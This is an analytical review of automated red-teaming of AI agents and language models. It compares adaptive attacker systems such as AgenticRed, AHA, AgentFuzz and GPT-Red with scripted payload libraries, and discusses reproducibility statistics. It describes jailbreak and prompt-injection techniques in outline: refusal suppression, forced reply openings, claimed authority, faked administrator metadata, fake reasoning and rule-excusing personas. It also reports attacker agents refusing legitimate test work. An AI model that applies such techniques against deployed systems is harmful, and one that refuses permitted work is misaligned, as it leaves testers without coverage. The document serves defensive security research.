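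An outcome counted as harmful only if two model judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed that it was. Accepting either judge's verdict would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the target. The researchers inspected all 192 harmful outcomes and found no sign that the system had gamed the judges.

These paths are also new, but Jung and colleagues found them in a simulation and ran each configuration only once. Claude Opus 4.8 designed the scenarios and simulated the services' responses. A real messaging service might warn the agent that outsiders can read a channel, or refuse a call that the simulator allowed. The 192 harmful scenarios may also represent fewer than 192 separate flaws, and the researchers say their diversity measures describe the structure of the paths and don't count distinct causes.

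### Are "emergent" strategies new?

ASPIRE's six methods don't settle whether automated searches ever find new techniques. In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) gave a language model, GPT-5, unusual freedom to look for them. GPT-5 designs the attacking system and writes its code. In each generation it produces several systems, tests them on a small set of harmful requests, and adds the best to an archive that it draws on to design the next generation.

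The resulting attackers achieved high attack success rates against chat models, with 96% on Llama 2 7B and, without further tuning, 100% on GPT-5.1. Yuan and colleagues had five people check 200 results from the automatic judge. In 91% of the cases the judge marked as successes, a majority of the five agreed.

Yuan and colleagues describe the strategies in the best system as "emergent" and say that the model did more than recombine the systems in its archive. The model did go beyond the archive, which began with just two systems, and nobody programmed the strategies into this system, but other researchers had already published them. The strategies include forcing the opening words of a reply, rejecting replies that contain refusal phrases, and splicing halves of successful prompts together. Yuan and colleagues trace the jailbreaking techniques to earlier papers and credit the model's knowledge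 of the research literature.

The repetition across generations supports this reading. In one series of ten generations, every design used attack templates and some form of mutation and splicing, and eight used refusal suppression. Yuan and colleagues call the model's tendency to return to similar designs mode collapse, and acknowledge that it prevents the search from finding novel attacks. When they removed the stronger of the two starting systems, the search stopped improving after the second generation.

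AgenticRed also tested a version that rewarded diversity, measured as the distance between the embeddings of successful prompts. This distance grew steadily over the generations, which is reasonable evidence of new wording, but two prompts with distant embeddings can still use the same trick. The findings are best classed as new wordings and new combinations of known techniques, which may be all a tester needs to get past a particular defence.

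### Testing why an attack works

A claim to have found a new technique also requires evidence that the technique caused the success. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) designed AHA, the search system in *Agent Hacks Agents*, around this problem. Before AHA writes an attack, it must commit to a hypothesis about why the target will fail and what observation would refute that explanation. One hypothesis, that an agent accepts a claim of ownership in place of real credentials, would be refuted if the agent verified the ownership.

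After each attack, another model compares the record of the run with the hypothesis and labels the result confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. AHA keeps an explanation, which the researchers call a vulnerability concept, if it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack, and if

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four conclusive tests give 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. Three in five give 4/7, or 0.57, which isn't.

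The search produced 117 concepts in eight families. The largest family was claimed authorization, and others included splitting harm across steps, fake trust signals and fictional framing. Most of these would be familiar to readers of lists such as PIAtlas. Some applications are more interesting. In one, a series of routine edits to a configuration file, each harmless by itself, removed the security scan from a company's software release process.

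Mao and colleagues also tested the explanations by repairing the condition that each family depended on, for example by checking authorization before a privileged action. On AgentHazard, a benchmark of attacks through conversation, these repairs reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 36 percentage points. This supports the explanations and is the kind of evidence a new technique would need, but it doesn't show that these techniques are new.

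Every ten attempts, a separate "critic" model audits the concepts for weak hypotheses and gaps in coverage. In an ablation in one setting, removing the critic lowered the success rate during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but it lowered success on unseen tasks by almost 18 points. Attackers with similar success rates during the search can therefore produce findings that differ greatly in how well they work on other tasks.

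The "production agents" in the title were the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, but they ran in sandboxes on models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. A successful attack could therefore reflect a weakness in the substitute model that customers using the product's usual model would never encounter. The benchmarks' own judges decided the outcomes, and the paper's ethics statement mentions sandboxing but no reports to the two vendors. The findings are well-tested explanations of mostly known techniques, without evidence of defects that a maintainer has confirmed.

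### Flaws in published software

Evidence of previously unknown defects is strongest for ordinary software bugs in agents. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a tool for finding such bugs by fuzzing, which means sending a program many varied inputs to see what breaks. AgentFuzz looks for places where text from a user can reach a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database, without adequate checks.

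In the shop, the order-lookup tool might paste whatever order number the model supplies directly into a database query. A customer could then send an "order number" that contains a database command. Such attacks are decades old, but here the customer's message must also get the model to choose the lookup tool and pass the command on unchanged.

AgentFuzz therefore starts with the application's source code. It finds chains of function calls that end in a dangerous operation, and a language model uses the function names to write requests that might trigger them. The tool scores each request by how well its meaning fits the function and how close its execution came to the dangerous operation. It then rewrites the most promising requests to reach a different function or satisfy a condition in the code. This is agent-driven testing because each result affects the next request, although its attacker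 has much less freedom than ASPIRE's.

AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the 20 widely used open-source agent applications it tested. Liu and colleagues report that all 34 were exploitable and that they notified the developers. At publication, 23 of the flaws had CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known software vulnerabilities. A CVE number means that an authority in the CVE programme accepted the report, but that authority isn't always the maintainer. The flaw in the paper's worked example, which let a user's request run code on the server, has since been patched. The 34 flaws are therefore solid discoveries, but the published counts don't show how many the maintainers confirmed.

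A later fuzzer, AgentDoS, looks for requests that make an agent exhaust its computing resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports that AgentDoS found 36 unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents, and that 15 of the vulnerabilities received CVE numbers. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 75 open-source repositories for similar paths from prompts to dangerous operations. The developers' responses are clearer in this case, since they confirmed seven of the vulnerabilities and fixed five.

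These totals are small compared with the success counts from benchmarks, partly because each flaw counted requires correspondence with a maintainer. They also cover a narrow class of flaw. A program can recognise that unauthorised code has run, but when an assistant relies too readily on its own notes, there may be no faulty line of code to fix.

### Would a script have missed them?

To show that a script would have missed a flaw that an agent found, testers have to run the script on the same target. They also have to name the script, because any path can be scripted once a tester has found it and saved the test.

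Mao and colleagues come closest to meeting this objection. They tested AHA and five search methods, and also replayed the payloads that the benchmarks' creators had published. Each method had one attempt per unseen task, with no feedback during the test. The following success rates are averages over the two coding agents and three models. AutoRISE, which develops an attack program, had the highest overall average of the five search methods.

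| Benchmark | Published payloads | AutoRISE | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 60.0% | 54.1% | 76.1% |
| AgentDyn | 8.0% | 6.3% | 22.6% |
| DTap | 42.9% | 38.1% | 42.2% |
| Average | 37.0% | 32.8% | 47.0% |

The paper emphasises AHA's 14-point lead over the strongest search method. A script that replayed published payloads did better than that method, so AHA's lead over the script was 10 points, and it had no lead on DTap. Five search methods, each using a language model, did worse on average than the script.

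The rates also put a lower limit on how many breakable scenarios each method missed. On AgentDyn, with Codex running DeepSeek's model, AHA broke 23 of 56 scenarios and the published payloads broke six, so the script missed at least 17 that AHA broke. On DTap, however, with Codex running Moonshot's model, the payloads broke 57 of 98 scenarios and AHA broke 52, so AHA missed at least five that the script broke.

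Part of AHA's advantage came from stronger models. It used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the rival methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to search for attacks. When Mao and colleagues ran AHA on Qwen-3.7-Max against Claude Code with DeepSeek's model, it still beat the published payloads on AgentHazard (70.0% vs. 64.4%) and AgentDyn (33.9% vs. 23.2%), but did slightly worse on DTap (53.1% vs. 56.1%). The script also had only one payload per task, and a larger library might have closed more of the gap.

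Yuan and colleagues use a rougher control for AgenticRed, the published results for Jailbroken, which began in 2023 as a collection of hand-made templates and encodings. On DeepSeek-R1, Jailbroken had an attack success rate of 99.0%, so AgenticRed's 100% was only one percentage point higher. On GPT-5.1, Jailbroken's rate was 29.5% and AgenticRed's was 100%. Because the Jailbroken results come from another study, differences in the number of attempts or in the judging could affect the gap.

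The main comparison for AgentFuzz was with LLMSmith, which reads source code and sends no payloads. Existing approaches had missed 24 of the 34 flaws. This is good evidence that AgentFuzz can find flaws that code analysis misses, but it doesn't show what a payload library would have found. Somebody could still test a payload library on the same applications, because the published package for *Make Agent Defeat Agent* lists the versions that the researchers attacked.

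Neither ASPIRE nor X-AgentRed has a fixed-payload control. The X-AgentRed comparison included STAC, which sent the same 250 prepared scenarios to every target but adapted its follow-up messages to the replies, so it is only partly a script. Adding a control to ASPIRE would take little work. For each of the 96 vulnerabilities, a tester could keep ASPIRE's user request and entry point, replace its payload with AgentDojo's standard template aimed at the same consequence, and run the test again.

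## Reports from competitions, consultants and developers

People in competitions and commercial work choose which method to use on each target, whereas researchers made that choice in the experiments and searches described so far. Letting people choose makes the results more realistic, but those who automate may differ from those who don't in skill, patience or the problems they take on.

### A year of competition data

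One large data set comes from Crucible, a free platform run by the security company Dreadnode. Its challenges are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a system built on a language model protects a secret string (the flag) and the participant tries to extract it. Participants can type into a chat window or write a program that sends messages to the same challenge. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. A signed token confirms each solution, so the data contain few of the judging errors that affect most red-teaming figures.

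Participants who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Both figures count a challenge as solved however many attempts it took, and only 2% of all attempts succeeded.

Mulla and colleagues inferred from the logs whether participants worked manually or used automation, without asking them. They divided the logs into sessions wherever a participant paused for more than five minutes. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. A classifier trained on these labels then flagged suspicious sessions using features such as the number of requests and the regularity of their timing. Two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, reviewed the flagged sessions, and a session was labelled automated if either model classified it that way. The researchers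 acknowledge that this probably misclassifies some manual sessions.

A more serious problem is that the number of requests helps determine whether a session is classed as automated, and sending more requests also makes success more likely. Someone who gives up after four messages counts as a manual failure. The published averages, 472.5 attempts for automation and 8.0 for manual work, show how uneven the comparison is. Mulla and colleagues describe them as averages per session, but 868 automated sessions of that length would total about 410,000 attempts, almost twice the whole data set. The numbers add up if each average refers to one participant's work on one challenge.

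| | Some automation | By hand only |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of participant and challenge | 347 | about 6,280 |
| Solved | 69.5% | 47.6% |
| Average attempts per pair | 472.5 | 8.0 |
| Attempts per solved challenge | about 680 | about 17 |

On this reading, automation was used in 5% of the pairs and produced about 77% of the attempts. The two success rates are therefore like ASR@k with very different values of k. They show that people who automated succeeded more often, but not that their messages were better.

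The study can't show whether scripts or agents work better, because it groups them together as "automated", a category that covers brute force, evolutionary search and any other attack sent by a program. Mulla and colleagues say that many of the automated approaches adjusted to feedback, but don't say how many. In their main example, a chatbot had access to a database with one forbidden table. The winning message, the 614th in its session, misspelled the table's name inside a comment. That message could have come either from a fixed list of variations or from a language model that had read the earlier error messages.

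The automated group also includes 187 pairs in which the participant had both manual and automated sessions. A success in one of these counts for automation even if the participant found the flag by hand. The success rate was 63.1% for these hybrid pairs and 76.9% for pairs with only automated sessions. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated execution. These rates don't support that advice, but it may still be right, since many participants probably began to automate only when they were struggling with a challenge.

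### Did people automate the problems that suited it?

Mulla and colleagues warn that automation tends to appear on harder problems, because anyone who can solve a challenge in five minutes has little reason to write a program. Two challenges fit this description. About 85% of the 26 participants automated the database challenge and 48% of 33 automated another called deeptweak, and nobody solved either by hand.

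Across all 30 challenges, though, the choice of problem explains little of the gap between automated and manual success rates. The published table gives the manual success rate for each challenge and the share of participants who automated it. Weighting the manual rates by where people used automation gives an average of about 48%, practically the same as the original 47.6%. Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of those rates are based on only one or two automated solutions.

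Differences between participants are harder to rule out. Those who are able and motivated to write an attack program are probably more skilled and persistent than the average participant, and about 41% of all participants never solved a challenge. Comparing the same person's automated and manual work would reduce this problem. This should be possible from the logs, because participants tried four challenges each on average.

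The study is less convincing on which kinds of problem suit automation. Mulla and colleagues say that automation excels at systematic exploration and that people do better when a problem needs a creative leap. One participant did extract a flag in 12 messages by presenting the request as a riddle game. But manual solutions were 6.7 times faster than automated ones on a challenge that the researchers class as systematic exploration.

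### AIRTBench

Dreadnode's next study, *AIRTBench* (2025), tests whether language models can carry out such attacks by themselves, on 70 challenges where they see only the target's responses. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports that the best model solved 61%, or about 43 challenges. That score is from June 2025 and probably understates what current models can do.

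Several AIRTBench challenges have the same names as puzzles on Crucible, including turtle, which only 11% of human participants had solved. The benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent can carry out every step of solving a puzzle that has a definite answer. It doesn't show how many of the 70 challenges a payload library would have solved. A library might well have solved some, since 28% of all messages sent to Crucible's easiest challenge succeeded.

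Dheekonda and colleagues also cite an efficiency advantage of more than 5,000 times over human operators on difficult tasks. A ratio like this depends heavily on how the researchers timed the humans. On Crucible, Mulla and colleagues counted all the time from a participant's first message to the solution, including nights and holidays, and the average for the turtle challenge was 1,015 hours. If the 5,000 figure is based on similar timing, most of it could reflect time when nobody was working. *AIRTBench* lists costs from 11 cents to $369 for a single challenge.

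### An agent that configures known attacks

Dheekonda and colleagues cite the 69.5% from Crucible as a reason to build red-teaming agents, although that figure doesn't distinguish agents from scripts. Their agent works one level above the attackers described so far. It draws on a library of more than 45 attack methods, 450 transforms (Dreadnode's word for changes such as encoding or a new persona) and 130 scorers. The operator types a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks a method, sets its parameters, writes a Python script that runs the attack, and summarises the results. The operator can then ask for a different method or another transform without explaining the goal again.

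In the published case, from May 2026, one operator used the agent to test Llama Scout, a Meta model from April 2025. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that the agent ran 674 attacks for 68 goals in about three hours, with an attack success rate of 85%. Of the three methods it used, Crescendo and GAP, a relative of TAP, succeeded every time, and TAP succeeded less often. Among the transforms, a persona that excuses the model from its rules had a 100% success rate, and Base64 had a 75% success rate.

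Each of these "attacks" is a search in which an attacker model makes several attempts and revises them, so the 85% is closer to ASR@k than to ASR per attempt. The comparison between transforms is also doubtful, because the agent seems to have left out about a third of the 1,020 possible combinations (three methods and five transform variants for each of 68 goals). If it paired Base64 mostly with TAP, the 75% could reflect the method as much as the encoding.

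Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the agent differs from garak, PyRIT and promptfoo in its "interaction paradigm, not attack catalog". It saves the operator from learning a library and writing code, which could help a small firm a great deal if nobody there knows PyRIT. It would not by itself find a flaw that the same methods would miss if a person had configured them.

The agent could still improve results by choosing attacks well. Its published recommendations include TAP or PAIR for an unfamiliar target, and multi-turn conversations for a model that resists single messages. These rules are simple enough to put in a configuration file. A better test would compare the agent's selection with a standard grid and a random selection, using the same library, target, judge and budget. Llama Scout would be a poor target for this test because two of the three methods never fail against it,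 which leaves very little for good selection to improve.

Testing the claim in the paper's subtitle, that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, also requires a comparison with expert operators. According to Help Net Security, nobody has formally made one. Dheekonda told the site that skilled people still do better at long-range reasoning, context-dependent social engineering, and new kinds of target. The three hours cover only a small part of the library, and a comprehensive assessment takes days.

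All of this comes from a company describing its own product, and one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5, served as both attacker and judge. The judge's score also helps determine the severity label, so a goal in the harmful-content category becomes a "Critical" finding if it scores at least 0.9, whatever the application is for. Help Net Security warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security, and that somebody still has to decide which findings reflect a real risk.

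### When the attacking agent refuses

Kimi was chosen because heavily safety-trained models refuse to build attacks involving subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. Dheekonda said that the orchestrating agent sometimes refuses legitimate test work because its underlying model interprets the operator's goal as harmful.

Scripts don't refuse goals, since they send stored payloads whatever the content. An agent's refusals are likely to leave gaps in coverage of the most serious harms, which testers most need to examine. When a report shows no successes in a category, a refusal by the agent can also look like resistance by the target, so testers need to count refused goals as untested.

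Switching to a more compliant model restores coverage but may change the quality of the attacks, as with PyRIT. Dheekonda gave no figure for how often refusals happen, so it is unclear how much of a typical assessment they affect.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained for internal use and doesn't release. The paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train against each other. Training starts from an ordinary task, such as an agent reading email. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal and may edit one thing the agent will read, such as the body of a message. It can try drafts on the target and revise them based on the results before submitting a final version, which earns nothing if it breaks the rules about what a real attacker could control. GPT-Red earns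 a reward when the attack works, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing its task.

Before the main training run, Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with attempts guided by feedback, a comparison that the AgentDojo experiments lacked. They gave an untrained attacker model the same number of calls to a target in both conditions, but only in the feedback condition did it see the result of each attempt before writing the next. Feedback produced a higher ASR, and the advantage grew with the number of calls.

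This is good evidence that feedback helps beyond the extra attempts that usually come with it. But feedback may help a customer less than it helped OpenAI. The attacker's tool can return the target's complete run, the probabilities of its words, and comments from model judges, whereas a shop testing a supplier's assistant might see only the reply.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's blog post *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as one of average ASR, which may be a different quantity. They also report that an ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had no access to the target and did much better when it had access, so access and iteration probably account for a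 good part of GPT-Red's lead. In a footnote, they add that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

### Collapse and novelty

In preliminary runs with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Adaptive attackers showed the same tendency on AgentDojo, though the training effort here was much larger. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also reports that a trained attacker often learned a small set of tactics. It proposes rewarding the attacker for attacks that differ from its past ones, as well as for succeeding.

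GPT-Red was trained against many targets with different strengths so that no one trick would work on all of them. To see whether this helped, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks that had beaten one model on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each target. The test doesn't show how many techniques the attacker used, because two wordings of the same trick can work on different models. The claim that the finished GPT-Red's attacks are strongly diverse rests on the researchers' reading of them, and nobody has published its technique coverage.

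There is better evidence that it found something new. An early version produced attacks disguised as the target's own reasoning, so the model treats the planted text as a conclusion it has already reached. OpenAI says that these succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues note that outside researchers discovered the same attack at about the same time, which makes the discovery less original but also makes the technique less likely to be a quirk of OpenAI's tests. The technique still appears to be new, whereas AgenticRed mostly recombined published ones.

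The closest case to the refund assistant is a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red was given a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals. It had to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have the agent order something costing over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live machine. For the price change, it used invented metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Faking authority is an old technique, but someone writing a stock payload would have had to guess what this agent accepted as a sign of authority, while GPT-Red could find out by using the simulation.

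### Developers on fixed tests

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and then tested the result in several ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Replay of human attacks from the competition | No successes, after correction of one grading error |
| GPT-Red searching afresh in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% ASR |
| Indirect attacks, data sets and domains kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
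| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |

The first two rows use closely related scenarios. A tester who only replayed the saved human attacks would have concluded that the model was immune, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded occasionally. The third row shows much greater weakness, but it covers different, deliberately difficult material. The 0.05% figure is the least informative about other attackers, because GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red itself.

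Wallace and colleagues argue more generally that attack data sets are limited in size, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and remain open to adaptive attackers. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a speaker from Gray Swan, which hosts red-teaming competitions, similarly says that benchmarks without adaptive attacks give a false sense of security. Both have an interest in this conclusion, because OpenAI had built an adaptive attacker and Gray Swan offers an alternative to benchmarks. The argument is plausible, but neither statement is a measurement of how far fixed tests mislead.

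Google DeepMind (2025) says it built an automated system to attack Gemini because searching for weaknesses by hand was slow and inefficient. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against the defences of Gemini 2.0, now an old model, in 16 of 24 cases. A fixed test would therefore usually have overstated how well the defences worked, but in the other eight cases adapting the attacks did not increase the success rate.

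Public information about the newest Gemini is less useful for comparing methods. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on resistance to jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi notes that Google used both human and automated red-teaming, that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds", and that the model resisted prompt injections in most test scenarios. A model could pass a threshold because it is robust or because the attacks were weak, and these summaries don't separate the automated attackers' findings from those of people.

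## What happens when a test is run again

Suppose the tester gets $500 out of the shop's assistant in March, and the shop adds a warning to the assistant's instructions. In April the tester runs the test again to see whether the flaw is gone. Running the test again could mean three things.

Replaying the saved email shows whether that email still works, and rerunning the whole scan shows whether the success rate and the list of working emails have changed. Repeating a search means giving the attacker model the same goal and budget and having it start from scratch. This shows how likely the method is to find any email that works. A replay can fail while a repeated search succeeds, because the warning may stop one wording but not others.

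*Agentic Security* urges vendors to state which kind of reproducibility they offer. Its researchers saw the need for this when two customers of their testing platform each reran a scan on unchanged code, with the same model version, and got a different number of findings than before.

### What can change between runs

| What can change | Replay of one finding | Rerun of a scripted scan | Repeat of an adaptive search |
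|---|---|---|---|
| The target's random choices | Yes | Yes | Yes, and each reply affects later attacks |
| The target's version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attacker model | Not involved | Only if it writes new payloads | Yes |
| The judge | Yes | Yes | Yes, and its verdicts can steer the search |
| The tool's version | Only how it delivers the payload | Probes, judges and defaults | The same, plus the search method |
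| The application's state | Yes | Yes, even during the scan | Yes, even during the search |

Even a single replay may fail just because the application's state has changed, for example if the assistant has already refunded the order that the email cites.

Model updates can affect the target, the attacker and the judge. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may update a model without changing its name. *Agentic Security* reports that its attacker model began refusing tasks it had performed the week before, although the researchers had changed no code. The paper attributes the refusals to a change in the provider's safety classifier. It recommends using dated model versions and running a short check before each campaign to confirm that the attacker model still performs its tasks.

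New versions of a tool can also change the test. The reference site for garak describes the project as under active development, so this year's scan may use different probes and detectors from last year's. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 but by only 7.6 in version 1.0. The benchmark's developers warn against reading this as an improvement in safety, because they changed the models, requests, attacks and judges between versions.

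Some agents also keep information from earlier runs. ASPIRE, Google's path-finding system, stores lessons such as when to abandon an exhausted route, and He and colleagues designed it to use them in later runs. A second run with that memory continues the first, so to repeat the search, the tester has to restore the memory to its original state.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

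A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token and draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, a random seed determines the random numbers used in the draws. Setting the temperature to zero or reusing the same seed should give the same output every time, but only if the model calculates the same probabilities each time.

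A hosted model often responds differently when the same test is run again. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The calculation can give exactly the same result each time for a given batch, but the customer doesn't control which other requests are in it.

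A tiny rounding difference can change a reply when two tokens are almost equally probable. If the shop's assistant is about equally likely to begin with "Refunded" or "Sorry", the difference can determine which word it picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that word. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed only controls the random draws, while rounding changes the probabilities.

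Caching can also cause differences between runs. Servers often store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it, which changes how much of the prompt they compute at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines the differences caching causes by sending every request alone, so that batching can't explain them. The number format matters too. In measurements from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the top token varied about 4.5 to 11 times as much with BF16, a common format with coarse rounding, as with the finer FP16.

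Differences between runs are usually small. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds, differences were sparse and concentrated at a few token positions. But one changed token may be enough to make a model issue a refund that it refused in another run.

Testers who run a model on their own hardware can remove much of this variation by using software whose results don't depend on the batch. This makes a replay easier to interpret, but testing only at temperature zero can hide flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, more requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one, so 49 attempts succeeded on many more requests. If customers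 use the assistant at a higher temperature, testers should also test it at that temperature.

### How much replies vary

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 5–12% of requests got more than one label across the five runs at temperature zero, and 13–24% did at temperature 1.0.

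These rates overstate how often an attack would switch between success and failure, because many changes were between refusals and partial answers. Over all 20 runs, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so borderline requests also account for much of the average instability.

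Larsen suggests three samples per request, or ten for more important decisions, based on how often a small sample agrees with the majority label from all 20 runs. Agreement with the majority is a poor standard for red-teaming because if a request succeeds in four of 20 runs, the majority label is "refusal", and a tester who never sees a success would count as correct.

Some fixed attacks are much more repeatable. *Are You Sure?* (2026) ran nine attack scenarios ten times each on six models for an experiment on whether people notice when an agent misleads them. Success rates were above 93% on all six models, and GPT-4o's was 98.9% (89 of 90 runs). The scenarios aren't typical, because the experiment required attacks that worked for practically every participant, but they show that a replayed attack can succeed almost every time.

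### How much searches vary

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated part of an experiment with a model-driven attacker three times. The standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points across three targets in two settings each, with an average of 7.1. The published means and deviations are consistent with groups of only six or ten scenarios. If so, the largest deviation reflects a difference of just two scenarios between runs. The full experiment had 320 tasks per model, so its overall success rate should be steadier, but a ten-point difference in one small category could easily be chance.

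A steady ASR can also hide a changing list of findings. The agent in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tries to reproduce known flaws in Linux, and its developers ran it twice on the same 100 cases. It succeeded in 56 the first time and 52 the second. However, 11 cases succeeded only in the first run and seven only in the second. *Agentic Security* recommends measuring the overlap between two sets of findings, V₁ and V₂, as

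|V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

which is the number found in both runs divided by the number found in either. Here it is 45/63, or 71%. Further runs on the failures added just one success, so most of what this agent could find turned up within two runs.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) reports the largest repeat experiment. Four attacker models each made 100 separate attempts to break into a server with three deliberately vulnerable services. The share of runs that broke into all three ranged from 25% for a small Qwen model to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Strategies varied even among runs with the same outcome. Gemini used 48 different strategies in its 100 runs and GPT-4o-mini used 98, although both ran at a fairly low temperature of 0.3.

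One of Erdem's results shows how outside events can affect a rerun. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61 of 100 runs, and the other 39 ended early because Anthropic's service was overloaded. The 61% success rate therefore depends partly on how busy the service was at the time.

*Agentic Security* explains why long searches rarely repeat. If a run contains L random decisions, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way again, the chance that two runs agree throughout is at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99 and 200 decisions, that limit is about 13%. Lowering the temperature raises κ a little, but removing random decisions works better, for instance by using a fixed rule to choose which tool to test first.

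Both the Linux agent and Erdem's attackers worked on ordinary software, not AI systems. Nobody seems to have rerun a script and an agent on the same AI target and compared how much their findings varied. An agent has more sources of variation than a script, but how much they affect its findings in practice is unknown.

### How much judges vary

A judge can also label identical replies differently. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text five times at temperature zero, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama 3.1, it gave mixed labels for one of 643 such requests. The judge ran at temperature 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

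Tests of judges outside safety have produced conflicting results on how much verdicts vary between runs. They often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found alphas between 0.92 and 0.99 for 14 judges across repeated runs on MT-Bench, a set of general questions, and Qwen 3 8B had the highest. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found an alpha of only 0.56 for a Qwen 3 model on MT-Bench, and the model gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Differences in model size, instructions or settings might explain the gap. Because a judge's name is a poor guide to its consistency, testers have to measure that consistency in their own setup.

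A judge that gives the same score each time can still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges that scored each answer three times. One repeated its score 97.3% of the time and the other 92.3%, but the more consistent judge agreed less well with people.

### How many repeats are enough

The number of repeats needed depends on what the tester wants to show. If an email works in 20% of trials, the chance that five replays all fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so five failures are weak evidence that the shop has fixed the flaw. With 14 replays, that chance falls to about 4%.

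If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the failure rate p could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failed attacks in a row would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails in all 20 replays, the upper bound on its success rate is about 15%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 replays, all of them failures. The shop might accept a 15% bound for rude replies but not for $500 refunds.

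Detecting an improvement takes far more trials. Suppose the warning has cut the success rate from 10% to 5%. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of trials for each version is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. With 10% and 5%, n is about 435, or 870 trials in total. garak's default of ten replies per text would give one success on average before the change and half a success after it.

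The trials also have to be independent. Sending one email 435 times, with the shop reset each time, supports a conclusion about that email. But sending 44 emails about ten times each is much weaker evidence about the library's techniques in general, because if an email has no chance of working, all ten copies will fail.

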